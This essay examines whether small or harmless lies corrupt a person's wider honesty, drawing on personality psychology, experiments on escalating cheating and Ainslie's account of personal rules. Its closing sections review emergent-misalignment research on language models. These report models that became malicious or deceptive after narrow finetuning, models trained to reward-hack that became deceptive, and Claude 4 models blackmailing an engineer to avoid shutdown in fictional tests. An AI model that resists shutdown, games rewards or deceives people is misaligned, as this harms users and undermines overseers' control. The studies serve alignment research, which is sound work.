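If-then patterns make it plausible that someone could tell harmless lies for years without becoming worse in other ways. Many parents tell their small children every December that Father Christmas brought the presents. Some keep this up for a decade and even forge letters from him, yet few of us suspect that they are becoming less honest on their tax returns. On Doris's view, the parents have a local trait. In Mischel and Shoda's model, their pattern should last as long as the underlying beliefs and feelings, and the links between them, do.

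The camp study can't show that a pattern lasts for a decade. Mischel and Shoda expect the system to stay the same "unless new learning, development, or biochemical changes occur". The moralist thinks telling lies is a way of learning to lie, and Mischel and Shoda's model doesn't rule this out.

The Father Christmas lie is also unusual because anyone can see its limits. People tell it at one time of year, to children below a certain age, and stop when the children no longer believe it. Tom can tell a white lie at any time or place, limited only by his own judgement that the truth would hurt and a lie would do no harm.

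One judgement like this can cover situations that look very different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the features of a situation that an observer would list, such as the place and the event, from those that matter to the person in it. A man who feels criticized at the bowling alley and at the office may react with the same defensiveness in both places, though they have little else in common. Likewise, Ruth's principle that harmless deception is all right could work as a single if-then pattern that applies to a present, a job reference, a medical form and an expense claim.

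Suppose Tom is selling his old car to a friend and knows that the gearbox is failing. She tells him she is thrilled to have found a car she can afford, and asks whether there is anything she should know. If he sees this as a question about money, his profile predicts that he will tell her the truth. If he sees it as a moment when the truth would spoil her happiness, he will probably lie. Both descriptions are accurate, but only the second saves him the price of a new gearbox. He can cheat her without deciding to if the kinder description comes to mind first.

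Part of this argument comes from Mischel and Shoda, who hold that what counts as a situation depends partly on how the person understands it, and that people partly create the situations they are in. It is an inference from their model that "harmless" is one such understanding, and that liars will stretch it when they have something to gain. This inference fits what Mazar and her colleagues suggest about small-scale cheating. The example of Tom and his gearbox is invented, and it illustrates only how a compartment could open, not how often one does.

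Tom may also have learned to be suspicious of his own kindness whenever money is involved. If so, noticing that he stood to gain would stop the lie, however happy his friend was, because some mental units in the model inhibit others. Many people seem to have such scruples. A judge, for example, might trust herself to be fair to her brother and still refuse to hear his case.

A compartment can be stable and still be unsafe. If the man with the sweater lies only about presents, his defence is fairly good, since he can easily tell what is a present and he gains little by lying. But if he lies whenever he thinks it will do no harm, then, like Ruth, he has to judge harm when he has a stake in the answer.

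### How separate habits might join up

Some philosophers think people can build real virtues from if-then patterns. Nancy Snow and Daniel Russell have both used Mischel and Shoda's model to defend an Aristotelian view of character against situationism. Roughly, the "if" in a pattern can be a morally important feature shared by many situations. A person who tells the truth whenever someone is relying on her word has a single if-then pattern that covers her family, her customers and the tax office.

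The encyclopedia urges caution, comparing character traits with its author's fear of rats, which a rat could trigger in the bedroom, at the office or by the pool. The model therefore allows for broad traits, but it doesn't show that people have them, or that any they do have are virtues. Doris and Harman could accept most of the model and still deny that most people are honest.

Robert Adams thinks that virtues can be real even if they are fragmentary. On his view, people learn good conduct separately in different areas of life and may later combine what they have learned into something more general. A girl might learn to play fairly at games and, separately, to tell her parents the truth, and realize only years later that she dislikes cheating and lying for the same reason.

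Peter Goldie suggests a way to speed this up. As Webber describes it, someone who is sociable only in certain settings can arrange his life so that he has to be sociable in more of them, and his narrow disposition will gradually broaden. Webber wonders whether this is practical, since a person with fragmentary traits would have a huge number to work on.

If good habits can join up in these ways, bad ones presumably can too, though this is again an inference and the two cases aren't quite parallel. A man who takes Goldie's advice wants his sociability to spread and looks for chances to practise it. The man with the sweater has no wish to become a better liar, so his habits would have to join up without his trying.

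The excuses he makes are one way this could happen. Suppose his wife teases him about the sweater on the way home and he says, "It made her happy, and nobody got hurt." A month later he returns a hire car with a small scratch on it and says nothing when the clerk asks about damage. The company is insured, he thinks, and nobody got hurt. He learned to flatter his grandmother and to keep quiet about scratches at different times and for different reasons, but he now excuses both in the same way. If he had praised the sweater without thinking and never had to defend it, he might not have had the excuse ready.

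## Whether one lie makes the next more likely

Psychologists have run many experiments on repeated dishonesty in the last decade or so, but in nearly all of them people repeat the same dishonest act. These experiments can show escalation, but there is much less evidence about transfer from one kind of dishonesty to another, which the corruption claim also depends on.

### Lies about a jar of pennies

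Garrett, Lazzaro and colleagues (2016), in *The Brain Adapts to Dishonesty*, ran the best-known experiment on escalation. Their 55 participants looked at photographs of glass jars that held between £15 and £35 in pennies, and advised a partner how much money was in each. The partner, who was working with the experimenters, supposedly had a worse view of the jar and believed that accurate guesses paid both of them. The researchers actually varied who gained when the partner guessed too high. They also included rounds in which accuracy did pay both, and used these to estimate how much each participant thought was in a jar. They could then measure each lie in pounds without asking participants whether they had lied.

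| Who gained from an overestimate | Average overestimate | Did the lies grow over 60 rounds? |
|---|---|---|
| The participant, at the partner's expense | £7.11 | Yes |
| Both of them | £12.84 | Yes |
| The partner, at the participant's expense | −£0.16 | No |

The correlation between the round number and the group's average lie was 0.66 in the first condition and 0.83 in the second. These figures look large because averaging over 55 people removes most of the noise. Within individual participants, the trend averaged less than 0.3. *The slippery slope of dishonesty* (Engelmann and Fehr, 2016), a commentary published with the study, calls the increase small but gradual.

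We can learn little about kind lies from the last row, because participants would have lost money by lying and hardly did so. Garrett and his colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, with 25 people. A lie benefited only the participant in one condition and only the partner in the other, and it cost neither of them money. People lied for their partners from the start, but only the lies that benefited the liar grew significantly. The difference between the two trends was also significant.

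This is a difficulty for the moralist, because the lies most like white lies didn't clearly escalate, let alone transfer. But 25 people are too few to rule out a small effect, and the kind lies did grow slightly, though that could have been chance. It also isn't obvious which condition fits the man with the sweater. He wants to please his grandmother, but he also escapes an awkward moment. If that counts as a benefit to him, his lie is more like the ones that paid both partners, which did escalate.

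Another 25 people from the first experiment did the task in a brain scanner. A region that earlier studies had linked with emotion, mainly the amygdala, responded less to a lie of a given size as the session went on. Bigger drops in the response tended to come before bigger increases in the size of the next lie. Tali Sharot, one of the researchers, explained in Scientific American's *Liar, Liar* that someone who cheats on her taxes feels bad the first time, which holds her back, but feels less bad the next time.

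The brain results are less secure than the behavioural ones. Tom Johnstone, a neuroscientist who was not involved in the study, told the magazine that the brain results needed replicating in a larger sample. Engelmann and Fehr want firmer evidence that emotion is involved, such as measurements of participants' bodily arousal as they lie. Garrett and colleagues themselves urge caution about inferring a feeling from activity in a brain region.

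### Starting with small temptations

In *The slippery slope* (2015), Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues asked whether people cheat more if the temptation builds slowly. In one of their four experiments, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect*, 73 students did three rounds of maths problems. After each round, they marked their own work and paid themselves from an envelope. A code on the papers let the researchers find out later who had cheated.

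One group earned $2.50 for each correct answer in each of three rounds. A second group earned nothing in the first two rounds and $2.50 in the third. A third group earned $0.25, then $1.00, then $2.50, and these students cheated at double the rate of the others.

The students who earned $2.50 throughout cheated less than those whose pay rose gradually, even though they also had two earlier rounds to practise in and more to gain from them. So the gradual increase itself seems to matter, not just having cheated before. Welsh and his colleagues think it makes cheating easier to justify, because taking an extra dollar seems only slightly worse to a student who has already excused taking an extra quarter. But there were only about 24 students in each group, so the true effect could be much smaller than a doubling.

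*The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (Köbis, van Prooijen and colleagues, 2017) found what looks like the opposite in four experiments. Each participant played a company's chief executive who could bribe a government official to win contracts (*Leaping into Corruption*, Scientific American). In the gradual version, a player could first invite the official to a banquet, which brought a partial advantage, and then pay for a holiday, which brought a complete one. In the abrupt version, the holiday was the only bribe available. The total cost was the same in both versions (*When a "Golden Opportunity" to Bribe Arises, It's Hard to Pass Up*, Association for Psychological Science).

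Players were more likely to commit the serious bribery when they could do it in one step rather than gradually. Jacobs reports in *We Don't Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior—We Jump Head First* that the odds were 4.82 times as high in the first experiment, which had 86 students. If 20% of players had fully bribed the official in the gradual version, for instance, that ratio would mean about 55% did so in the abrupt one.

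Part of this difference may be arithmetic, because a player on the gradual path has to decide to bribe twice. Suppose that 60% of players are willing to offer any given bribe, and that the first bribe has no effect on the second. Then 60% will pay for the holiday when it is the only offer, but only 36% will pay for both the banquet and the holiday. That alone would make the odds differ by a factor of about 2.7. So the experiments show that people don't need to work up to serious corruption, but they don't show that a small bribe makes a large one less tempting.

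Neither team tested the moralist's warning directly. Cheating a researcher out of a quarter and bribing an official with a banquet are small wrongs, but both are selfish from the start. In both studies, the later offence was also a larger version of the earlier one.

### When lying stops growing

Lying doesn't always escalate, even when people repeat the same selfish lie. Daniel Effron and his colleagues found in 2015 that cheating did not build up over a series of chances to cheat, but rose when people believed they had reached the last one.

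Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Less Unethical Behavior Happen?*, thought the payment rule might explain why Effron's result differed from Garrett's. Garrett had paid participants for one round chosen at random, and Effron had paid them for every round. Wu's team had 76 students roll a die on a computer 20 times and write down the results, with more money for higher numbers. Students paid for one random round lied more often as the rounds went on. Those paid for all 20 lied more often at first and then less often.

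The rise and fall may not be real, because the researchers fitted a curve that had to start from zero and would therefore rise and then fall even if students had lied at a constant rate. But a separate analysis that didn't depend on the curves also found that the two groups changed differently. In the first experiment in *Cognitive load promotes honesty*, which paid for all correct rounds, dishonesty also tended to decline over time. People who watch their earnings add up may decide that they have taken enough.

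Group averages can also obscure large differences between individuals. In *Dishonest behavior can transition to continuous ethical transgressions*, Reeck and Ariely (2025) asked students which side of a box had more dots. One answer paid ten times as much as the other, whether or not it was right. In one experiment with 78 students, 15 ended up giving the better-paid answer every time, while 47 stayed fairly honest. In an earlier experiment with 36 students, more than half became constant cheaters.

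These students also answered faster once they were cheating constantly, which Reeck and Ariely take as a sign that they had stopped thinking about each choice, though practice may explain some of the change. When the researchers offered a new round in which both answers would pay the same, 5 of the 15 constant cheaters chose it, although they would probably earn less. Among all the students who chose it, the bias towards the better-paid answer disappeared. Even an escalating habit can apparently end quickly when the temptation goes away and people have a moment to think.

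### Making up for a lapse

One lie could also lead to better behaviour. The Association for Psychological Science's *Crimes and misdemeanors* calls the evidence for a slippery slope mixed, because some people follow a lapse with a worse one while others try to make up for it. Psychologists call the second response moral cleansing. Moral licensing is the reverse, in which a good deed makes people readier to do something bad. According to the moral balance theory that Wu and his colleagues draw on, people allow themselves some wrongdoing but try not to go too far towards either good or bad behaviour.

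*Conscience Accounting* (Gneezy, Imas and Madarász, 2014) reports an experiment that fits this theory. People who had just lied to another player for money were more likely to give to charity than people who had told the truth. Character can't easily explain this difference, since we would expect people who lie for money to be less generous to begin with. The lie did affect their other conduct, by making them more generous.

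Researchers have pooled far more studies of licensing than of cleansing. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Moral Licensing* (Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg, 2015) combined 91 studies with 7,397 participants and found a fairly small effect of 0.31 standard deviations. Kuper and Bott (2019) then corrected for the tendency of journals to publish positive results, which reduced the estimate to about 0.18 with one method and to roughly zero with another. In *Green consumption does not make people cheat* (2019), Urban, Bahník and Kohlová tried three times, without success, to replicate a well-known finding that people cheat more after buying environmentally friendly products.

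So the moralist's opponents can't rely on balancing to keep people honest. If licensing is real, it may even support the moralist's case. The man with the sweater probably thinks of his lie as a small kindness. If he feels it earned him some moral credit, he might be a little more willing to pad an expense claim that afternoon, whereas someone who saw the same lie as a lapse might be more careful. Nobody seems to have tested this, and since the evidence for licensing in general is weak, any such effect would probably be small.

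### Withdrawn papers

Several prominent papers on dishonesty have turned out to be unreliable. In 2021 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* retracted a 2012 paper that claimed people fill in forms more honestly if they sign at the top instead of the bottom. Outside researchers had found strong evidence that the data in one of its experiments were fabricated. Dan Ariely and Francesca Gino were among the paper's authors. Journals retracted three more of Gino's papers in 2023. Ariely and Gino both deny fabricating data.

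Ariely also co-wrote Garrett's study and the one with Reeck. Neither those two papers nor the ones by Welsh and by Köbis appear to have been retracted. A large replication of Garrett's result by an independent team would still be useful.

Failed replications have also weakened the idea that people cheat only as far as they can without thinking worse of themselves. Nina Mazar and her colleagues had supported it with an experiment in which people who tried to recall the Ten Commandments cheated less. Verschuere and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment in 19 laboratories with more than 4,000 participants and found no such effect. People may still limit their cheating, but there is now less reason to think they do so to protect their view of themselves.

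### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have had people tell a kind or harmless lie and then measured a different sort of dishonesty. This is surprising, because the claim that small lies corrupt people is very old and psychologists have studied lying intensively.

One of Reeck and Ariely's experiments comes fairly close to a test of transfer, though it starts with a selfish lie. While 79 people did the dots task, half saw a running total of their earnings, and the other half saw how often they had chosen each side. About 10% of those who saw their choices became constant cheaters, compared with 45% of those who saw their earnings. Afterwards, the researchers asked everyone about taking a ream of paper from work.

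The constant cheaters judged the theft about as harshly as everyone else, but they expected to feel 0.6 of a standard deviation less ashamed if they took the paper themselves. That might be transfer, but people who feel little shame may also be more likely to cheat in the first place.

Comparing the two displays avoids this problem, because people were assigned to them at random. If cheating at dots made people laxer about theft, the group that saw its earnings should have been laxer on average, since it contained many more constant cheaters. There was no significant difference between the groups. But even if the whole 0.6 was transfer, we should expect a difference of only about 0.35 × 0.6, or 0.21 of a standard deviation, because the group that saw its earnings had only 35 percentage points more constant cheaters. A good chance of detecting that difference would have required around 350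 people in each group, and the study had about 40. The result is therefore very weak evidence either way, and it concerns what people said about theft, not whether they stole.

In *The Counterfeit Self* (2010), by Gino, Norton and Ariely, women who wore designer sunglasses they believed to be fake cheated more on later tasks than women who believed theirs were genuine. This would be good evidence that trivial fakery can lead to other dishonesty, but wearing sunglasses at an experimenter's request isn't lying. Two of its authors have also had other papers withdrawn, so it would be unwise to rely much on this result without an independent replication.

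A better experiment would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could have a friendly stranger give each participant a small handmade present, randomly chosen to be ugly or nice, and ask whether they liked it. A week later, in what looked like an unrelated study, everyone would roll a die in private and be paid according to the number they reported. The researchers would compare everyone given an ugly present, including those who said they disliked it, with everyone given a nice one, because people who choose to tell a white lie may differ from people who don't.

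Testing whether one white lie leads to more cheating would take many participants. If 30% of people would normally cheat on the die roll and one white lie raised that to 35%, the researchers would need nearly 1,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A single lie probably has a much smaller effect, if it has one at all. To test the effect of a habit, they would have to change how people talk to friends and relatives for months, which is harder to arrange and may well be why nobody has done it.

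### How a lie might change the liar

We have no direct evidence that dishonesty spreads from one kind of situation to another, so we have to ask whether the processes that could make it escalate would also make it spread.

Sharot describes a process of fading guilt, which resembles Mill's worry about weakening our feeling for the truth. There is some evidence that emotion restrains cheating. In an older study cited by Garrett and colleagues, students who took and responded to a drug that dampens bodily arousal were twice as likely to cheat on an exam as students who took a placebo. But people can get used to one thing and not another. A surgeon who no longer minds the sight of blood may still be afraid of spiders. Garrett and his colleagues suggest that a weaker amygdala response might affect other behaviour, such as risk-taking or violence, but they did not test this. White lies are also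 poor practice for overcoming guilt, since most people feel very little of it when they praise a bad present.

A lie might also change how the liar sees himself. Someone who notices that he keeps lying may conclude that he is a liar and stop trying to be anything else. That belief could affect him in many kinds of situation, so dishonesty in one could spread to others. But a white lie gives him little reason to draw that conclusion, because nearly everyone tells white lies and he can put his down to kindness. Thinking worse of himself could also lead him to make amends. The constant cheaters in the dots task rated their own conduct as less ethical than the others rated theirs, so at least some people can recognize that they are behaving badly and carry on.

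Excuses may also get easier with use. Psychologists call making such excuses moral disengagement, Albert Bandura's term for the ways people talk themselves out of applying their own standards. According to Reeck and Ariely, Welsh's team asked participants about their rationalizations just before the last chance to cheat. Participants whose payments had risen gradually made more excuses, and then cheated more. But the researchers didn't assign the excuses at random, so the excuses may have been a sign that a student already intended to cheat.

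This is probably the most promising of the three for the moralist, because one excuse can cover acts as different as praising the sweater and keeping quiet about the scratched hire car. But some excuses are narrower, such as "presents are for saying thank you", which can excuse praising the sweater but not keeping quiet about the car.

*Do Not Commit Evil Even if It is Small* (Ou, Sun and colleagues, 2019) lists ego depletion among the causes of the slippery slope. Ego depletion is the idea that self-control runs down with use, so someone who has resisted several temptations is more likely to give in to the next. But when 23 laboratories tested it with more than 2,000 participants in 2016, the average effect was close to zero. Even if the idea were correct, a tired person's honesty should recover after a rest, so their character would not be much corrupted.

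### Exceptions and precedents

The psychiatrist George Ainslie describes a different process in *Breakdown of Will* (2001). He starts from evidence that people and animals value a reward less the longer they have to wait for it, and that its value drops steeply over the first part of the delay and more gently after that. A common formula for this is

value now = A / (1 + kD)

where A is the size of the reward, D is the delay, and k is how impatient the person is.

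Suppose a man's girlfriend shows him a new painting every week, and he has to decide whether to say what he thinks. A lie would spare him an awkward minute, which is worth 4 to him immediately. The truth is worth 10, because she will trust his praise later, but he has to wait two weeks for that. If k is 1 and we measure time in weeks, the truth is worth 10/3, or about 3.3, when she asks. That is less than the lie, so he lies. A week earlier, the lie was worth 4/2 = 2 and the truth was worth 10/4 = 2.5, so he intended to be honest, but he changed his mind when she asked.

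Ainslie thinks that people deal with such reversals by making personal rules. The man stops treating each painting as a separate choice and sees what he does today as a sign of what he will do next week and the week after. If he expects to do the same thing on all three occasions, the sums change:

| | This week | Next week | The week after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie each time | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 7.3 |
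| Tell the truth each time | 3.3 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 7.8 |

Telling the truth is now the better choice, although nothing about today's painting has changed. He stays honest because he believes that if he lies today, he will probably lie on the other days too.

That belief rests on his record, so an exception can weaken it. Today he values honesty over the next two weeks at about 1.2 more than lying, which exceeds the 0.7 he gives up by telling the truth now. Now suppose he has broken the rule a few times and no longer thinks today's choice is much of a guide to his later ones. If telling the truth today makes only half as much difference to what he expects of himself, the later gain shrinks to about 0.6. That is less than 0.7, so he lies again. He is as impatient as before and cares as much about the truth, but he is less confident that he will keep his rule.

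Some experimental evidence suggests that linking choices together helps. Kirby and Guastello (2001) found that students were more willing to wait for a larger reward when they were deciding about a whole series of similar choices. But this research concerned rewards such as money, not lies, and didn't establish that one lapse weakens a rule about honesty.

The account also fits Effron's finding that people cheat more when they think it is their last chance. A last choice can't set a precedent for later ones in the series, so the cheater gives up only what is at stake in that round. The large bribe in Köbis's game may have felt like a similar one-off opportunity. Effron attributed the last-chance cheating to a desire to avoid regretting a missed chance, and nobody has designed an experiment to decide between the two explanations.

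Unlike the usual version of the corruption claim, Ainslie's account doesn't depend on a global trait. The man's honesty with his girlfriend and his honesty on his tax return may come from separate dispositions, as the situationist holds. But if he has made a rule never to lie, it covers both situations, and breaking it in one gives him a reason to expect that he will break it in the other. He may even need the rule more than someone with a firm general character, because he has nothing else to make his conduct consistent.

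A precedent can also lead from a harmless lie to a harmful one, because a rule against all lying doesn't distinguish between them. Someone who has promised himself never to lie breaks that promise by lying about the sweater, just as he would by lying about a contract. This gives the policy reading the causal claim it lacked on its own. It also gives people another reason to refuse all white lies, much as many recovering alcoholics refuse even one drink.

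The warning applies only to people who have such a rule, and many people don't. Ruth has never promised herself to tell the truth about presents, so her three lies a year don't set a precedent for anything else. Ainslie also describes how people protect a rule by giving up on it within a limited area, which he calls a lapse district. A dieter might eat whatever she likes at weddings and keep to her diet otherwise. This works if the boundary is too clear for her to argue her way past it, as it is with weddings. Presents are nearly as good a boundary, but "when nobody gets hurt" is much worse, because the liar has to judge for himself whether anyone gets hurt.

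## Language models: when training on one bad behaviour spreads

Researchers can make two copies of a language model, train one on bad behaviour and the other on good, and ask both the same unrelated questions. This comes close to a comparison we can't make with a person, which is whether the same man would be less honest on his tax return if he had told his grandmother a white lie than if he hadn't. When Jan Betley and his colleagues ran this experiment on language models in 2025, the copy trained on bad behaviour also gave bad answers in settings that had nothing to do with its training.

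### Insecure code and unrelated questions

Betley works at Truthful AI, a nonprofit research group. His team finetuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for programming help and received code that a hacker could exploit. A typical request was for a function that copies a file. The examples did not label the code as insecure, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025).

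The work appeared in *Nature* in January 2026 as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. The team had finetuned the model to write insecure code, and it did so more than 80% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release on the paper. Surprisingly, it also gave some harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. It refused to give a recipe for napalm, but when asked for its wish, it said it wished it could kill humans who were dangerous to it. It suggested that a user who was fed up with her husband bake him muffins laced with antifreeze. Betley and his colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" means roughly that a model's conduct is at odds with human values.

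The model gave answers like these about 20% of the time on eight selected questions, while the original GPT-4o almost never did. But Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the team chose those questions after seeing which ones produced interesting behaviour. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%.

Even on the selected questions, four out of five answers were not misaligned, and the same question could produce a pleasant reply once and a malicious one the next time. "They're not coherent," Owain Evans, who founded Truthful AI, told Quanta Magazine. Like the man who deceives people one time in five, the finetuned model has no fixed vice but behaves worse on average.

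### The same code, with a different request

The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* describes several controls the team ran. They finetuned one copy of the model on the same requests with secure code as the answers, and it showed no misalignment, so finetuning on programming was not enough to cause the effect. They also compared the model trained on insecure code with a "jailbroken" one, finetuned to comply with harmful requests. The jailbroken model complied with such requests more often but gave fewer malicious answers to ordinary questions, so the insecure code had done something other than make the model less likely to refuse.

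In one control, users asked for insecure code for educational purposes. The answers were identical to those in the original experiment, but the model did not become misaligned.

This result bears on step 2 of the corruption claim. The same behaviour can fit many dispositions, and which one the training strengthened seems to have depended on the request. Giving someone the flawed code she asked for fits a disposition to be helpful, but slipping the same code to someone who trusts you fits a disposition to harm people while appearing to help them, which would affect much more than code.

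The control also limits what we can learn from the experiment about harmless lies. Code with a hidden flaw could seriously harm the user, so supplying it is closer to hiding a fault in a car's brakes than to praising a sweater. If a kind or innocent setting can stop bad behaviour from spreading, a model finetuned on kind falsehoods about presents might well behave no worse elsewhere.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) propose a mechanism for this spread in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They broke a model's internal activity into separate features, many of which have a recognizable meaning. One feature was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and weakening it in the finetuned models reduced their misalignment. The researchers suggest that a model learns to imitate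 many kinds of character from the text it first trains on, and that finetuning on harmful answers makes the characters likely to give such answers more prominent. The rest of those characters' conduct then comes along too. This is close to Anthropic's worry that a narrow rule can change a model's picture of itself.

### How much of the spread is dishonesty?

The antifreeze in muffins is an example of malice rather than dishonesty, which is what the corruption claim is about. But when Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the GPT-4o experiment, the largest increase was in deception, which rose by 23.1 percentage points. Untruthful answers on TruthfulQA, a standard test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, rose by 19.5 points, and misalignment on the researchers' own broader test rose by 13.4 points.

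Training a model on one bad behaviour doesn't always harm its honesty most. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), finetuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%, while its score on a test of honesty fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, including deception and flattery, and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could behave badly in quite different ways. So we can't judge how dishonest a model has become from its overall rate alone.

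A preliminary result from Wang and colleagues may come closest to what the moralist fears. They trained models to cheat on real programming tasks by getting the reward without properly solving the problem. These models scored 0% on the main test for malicious answers but became more deceptive in other settings. One kind of cheating seems to have led to other kinds of dishonesty without making the models generally malicious. However, the cheating was selfish in form, which makes it unlike a white lie.

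The effect also depends on the model and the data. Schreiber and Goldstein finetuned 12 open models on insecure code, twice each, and only two, both very large, became misaligned both times. But when Anna Soligo, Ed Turner and their colleagues used bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous tips about extreme sports, every model they tested became misaligned, including some of the smallest in general use. Within one model, the effect also varies by question. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) scored answers for harmlessness out of 100, and the averages ranged from 73 on some questions to 99 on others.

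### Why the broad lesson is easier to learn

A model trained to give bad medical advice could in principle learn only that narrow habit, but it usually learns something broader. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) investigate why in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*. They first had to produce a model with only the narrow habit, which was difficult. They describe how they did it in an earlier research update, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*.

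After ordinary finetuning on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, the model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. Mixing in good advice on other subjects didn't prevent the spread, even when only a sixth of the examples were bad. When the mix had enough good advice to stop the spread completely, the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time, so it had hardly learned the habit that the mixing was meant to confine to medicine.

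A penalty worked better. Training adjusts a model so as to reduce a number called the loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the answer in the training example. The researchers added a second term:

total loss = loss on the bad medical advice + λ × divergence from the original model on other subjects

The divergence is zero if the finetuned model gives every possible next fragment of text the same probability as the original did, and it grows as the two models' probabilities differ more. The researchers set λ, the weight given to this divergence. With a large enough λ, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions.

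So bad behaviour can be confined to a compartment, but in this case that required a separate training signal covering behaviour outside it. The team then compared the narrow solution with the general one in two ways.

The first was efficiency, which means fitting the training examples well with a small change to the numbers inside the model. The researchers scaled the change from finetuning up and down and recorded the loss on the medical examples at each size. The general solution reached a lower loss, usually with a smaller change. So a model that had become bad in general was, surprisingly, better at the narrow task of giving bad medical advice.

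The second was stability, or how well a solution survives a disturbance. If x is the change that finetuning made and y is random noise of the same size at right angles to it, the disturbed version is

x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + εy

With ε = 0.6, for example, x′ contains 0.8 of the original change and 0.6 of the noise, and its total size stays the same. The loss rose faster for the narrow solution at every level of noise. When the researchers removed the penalty and continued training a narrowly trained model, it went back to misbehaving in general.

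It is less clear why the narrow solution should be worse at its own task. In the discussion of the update, one commenter suggests that a narrow model has to recognize which questions are medical, and that errors increase the loss sharply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a general model always gives the bad answer a probability of 0.6. A narrow model gives it 0.9 on nine questions out of ten, but mistakes the tenth for a non-medical one and gives it 0.001. The narrow model's average probability is higher, at about 0.81. But the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability, so the narrow model's average loss is also higher, at 0.79 compared with 0.51. Another commenter objects that models are very good at recognizing medical questions and could treat the doubtful ones as medical. That objection seems fair, and the first commenter's suggestion remains a guess.

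In slides for a talk on the work, Soligo and colleagues also warn that their measures lack a strong theoretical grounding and that they haven't tested whether the measures predict how a model will generalize. Researchers badly need a way to predict this. According to The Decoder, Betley's team described possible results of the original experiment to AI safety researchers before publishing it, and the researchers rated the actual results as highly surprising. Zhang and colleagues offer some independent support for the idea that training tends towards the broad solution. They finetuned a model on risky financial advice while varying how the size of the training steps rose and fell, and none of the schedules clearly reduced the spread while teaching the task equally well.

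Schreiber and Goldstein kept the behaviour narrow in a simpler way, by stopping training early. In one run, a large model, DeepSeek-V3.1, had learned 93% of the insecure-code task after 8 of 40 steps but was no more misaligned than a copy trained on secure code. The model may already have learned the broad lesson weakly, so this result may not conflict with the need for a penalty. When Soligo's team used a smaller penalty, some models showed only the narrow behaviour until the researchers magnified the change made by finetuning, which caused them to misbehave in general. Schreiber and Goldstein also tested two of their early-stopped models with prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. DeepSeek-V3.1 did no worse than its secure-code copy, but Qwen3-235B behaved much like its fully trained version.

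### When good behaviour stays narrow

Training a model on narrow examples of good behaviour doesn't always make it good in general. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at Anthropic. Claude 4 models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional tests, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers generated similar scenarios in which the assistant passed up the chance to misbehave, and finetuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of them. Its rate of misconduct on three such tests fell only from 22% to 15%.

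The researchers then changed the answers so that the assistant discussed its ethical reasons as well as behaving properly, and the rate fell to about 3%. With almost three times as much of this training data, it fell to about 1%. But training on scenarios close to the test did not reduce misconduct on a wider set of automated audits they had kept separate.

A quite different set of examples worked better. In these, a user faced an ethical dilemma and asked for advice, and the assistant gave a thoughtful answer in line with Claude's constitution. Although the assistant never had to resist a temptation itself, this training matched the best result on the blackmail-style tests with about 1/28 as much text, and produced the best overall score on an older version of the wider assessment.

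Kutasov and his colleagues conclude that teaching the principles behind good conduct can work better than demonstrating the conduct alone. Reasons seem to matter, but they probably aren't the whole explanation. The larger set of test-like scenarios also included reasons, yet it led to worse results on the wider assessment than the advice did. The advice differed in its subjects, the assistant's role and the care that went into the answers. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, the rate of misconduct rose to 19%. The researchers were testing their own company's models, and they acknowledge that their tests cover a limited range of situations. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four further kinds of failure in advanced models from this year, including sabotaging code and assisting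 fraud.

The effects of narrow training on good behaviour can spread too. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and finetuned it on fewer than 150 examples of secure code. Its misaligned answers almost disappeared, and finetuning on correct health advice worked nearly as well. The results may differ because this training only had to restore behaviour the model had shown before, whereas Anthropic was trying to teach Claude how to behave in situations that its earlier safety training had barely covered.

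What a model learned before finetuning can also matter. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents about the values their developer intended, then finetuned both identically. The two models could end up with different values. So for good and bad conduct alike, how far a lesson spreads depends on what the examples teach and how they teach it, and a developer can't predict the spread from the narrowness of her examples alone. If she finetunes a model to praise ugly sweaters, the result may depend a great deal on whether the examples read like the work of an affectionate grandson or of a salesman.

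## Language models: when a trained behaviour stays tied to a cue

The compartmentalization objection relies on cases in which a model behaves badly only in contexts like those where it was trained to do so. Researchers have deliberately produced such cases by tying bad examples to a cue. They have also found them in models trained on a mix of good and bad examples, even though nobody had planted a cue.

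To judge a compartment, we need to know how often the model behaves badly when the cue is present and how often it does so when the cue is absent, which is the leakage. In most of these experiments, behaving badly means giving misaligned answers to the general questions from the original insecure-code experiment, so the figures measure the wider effects of the training and not only the behaviour in the training examples.

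### A cue planted on purpose

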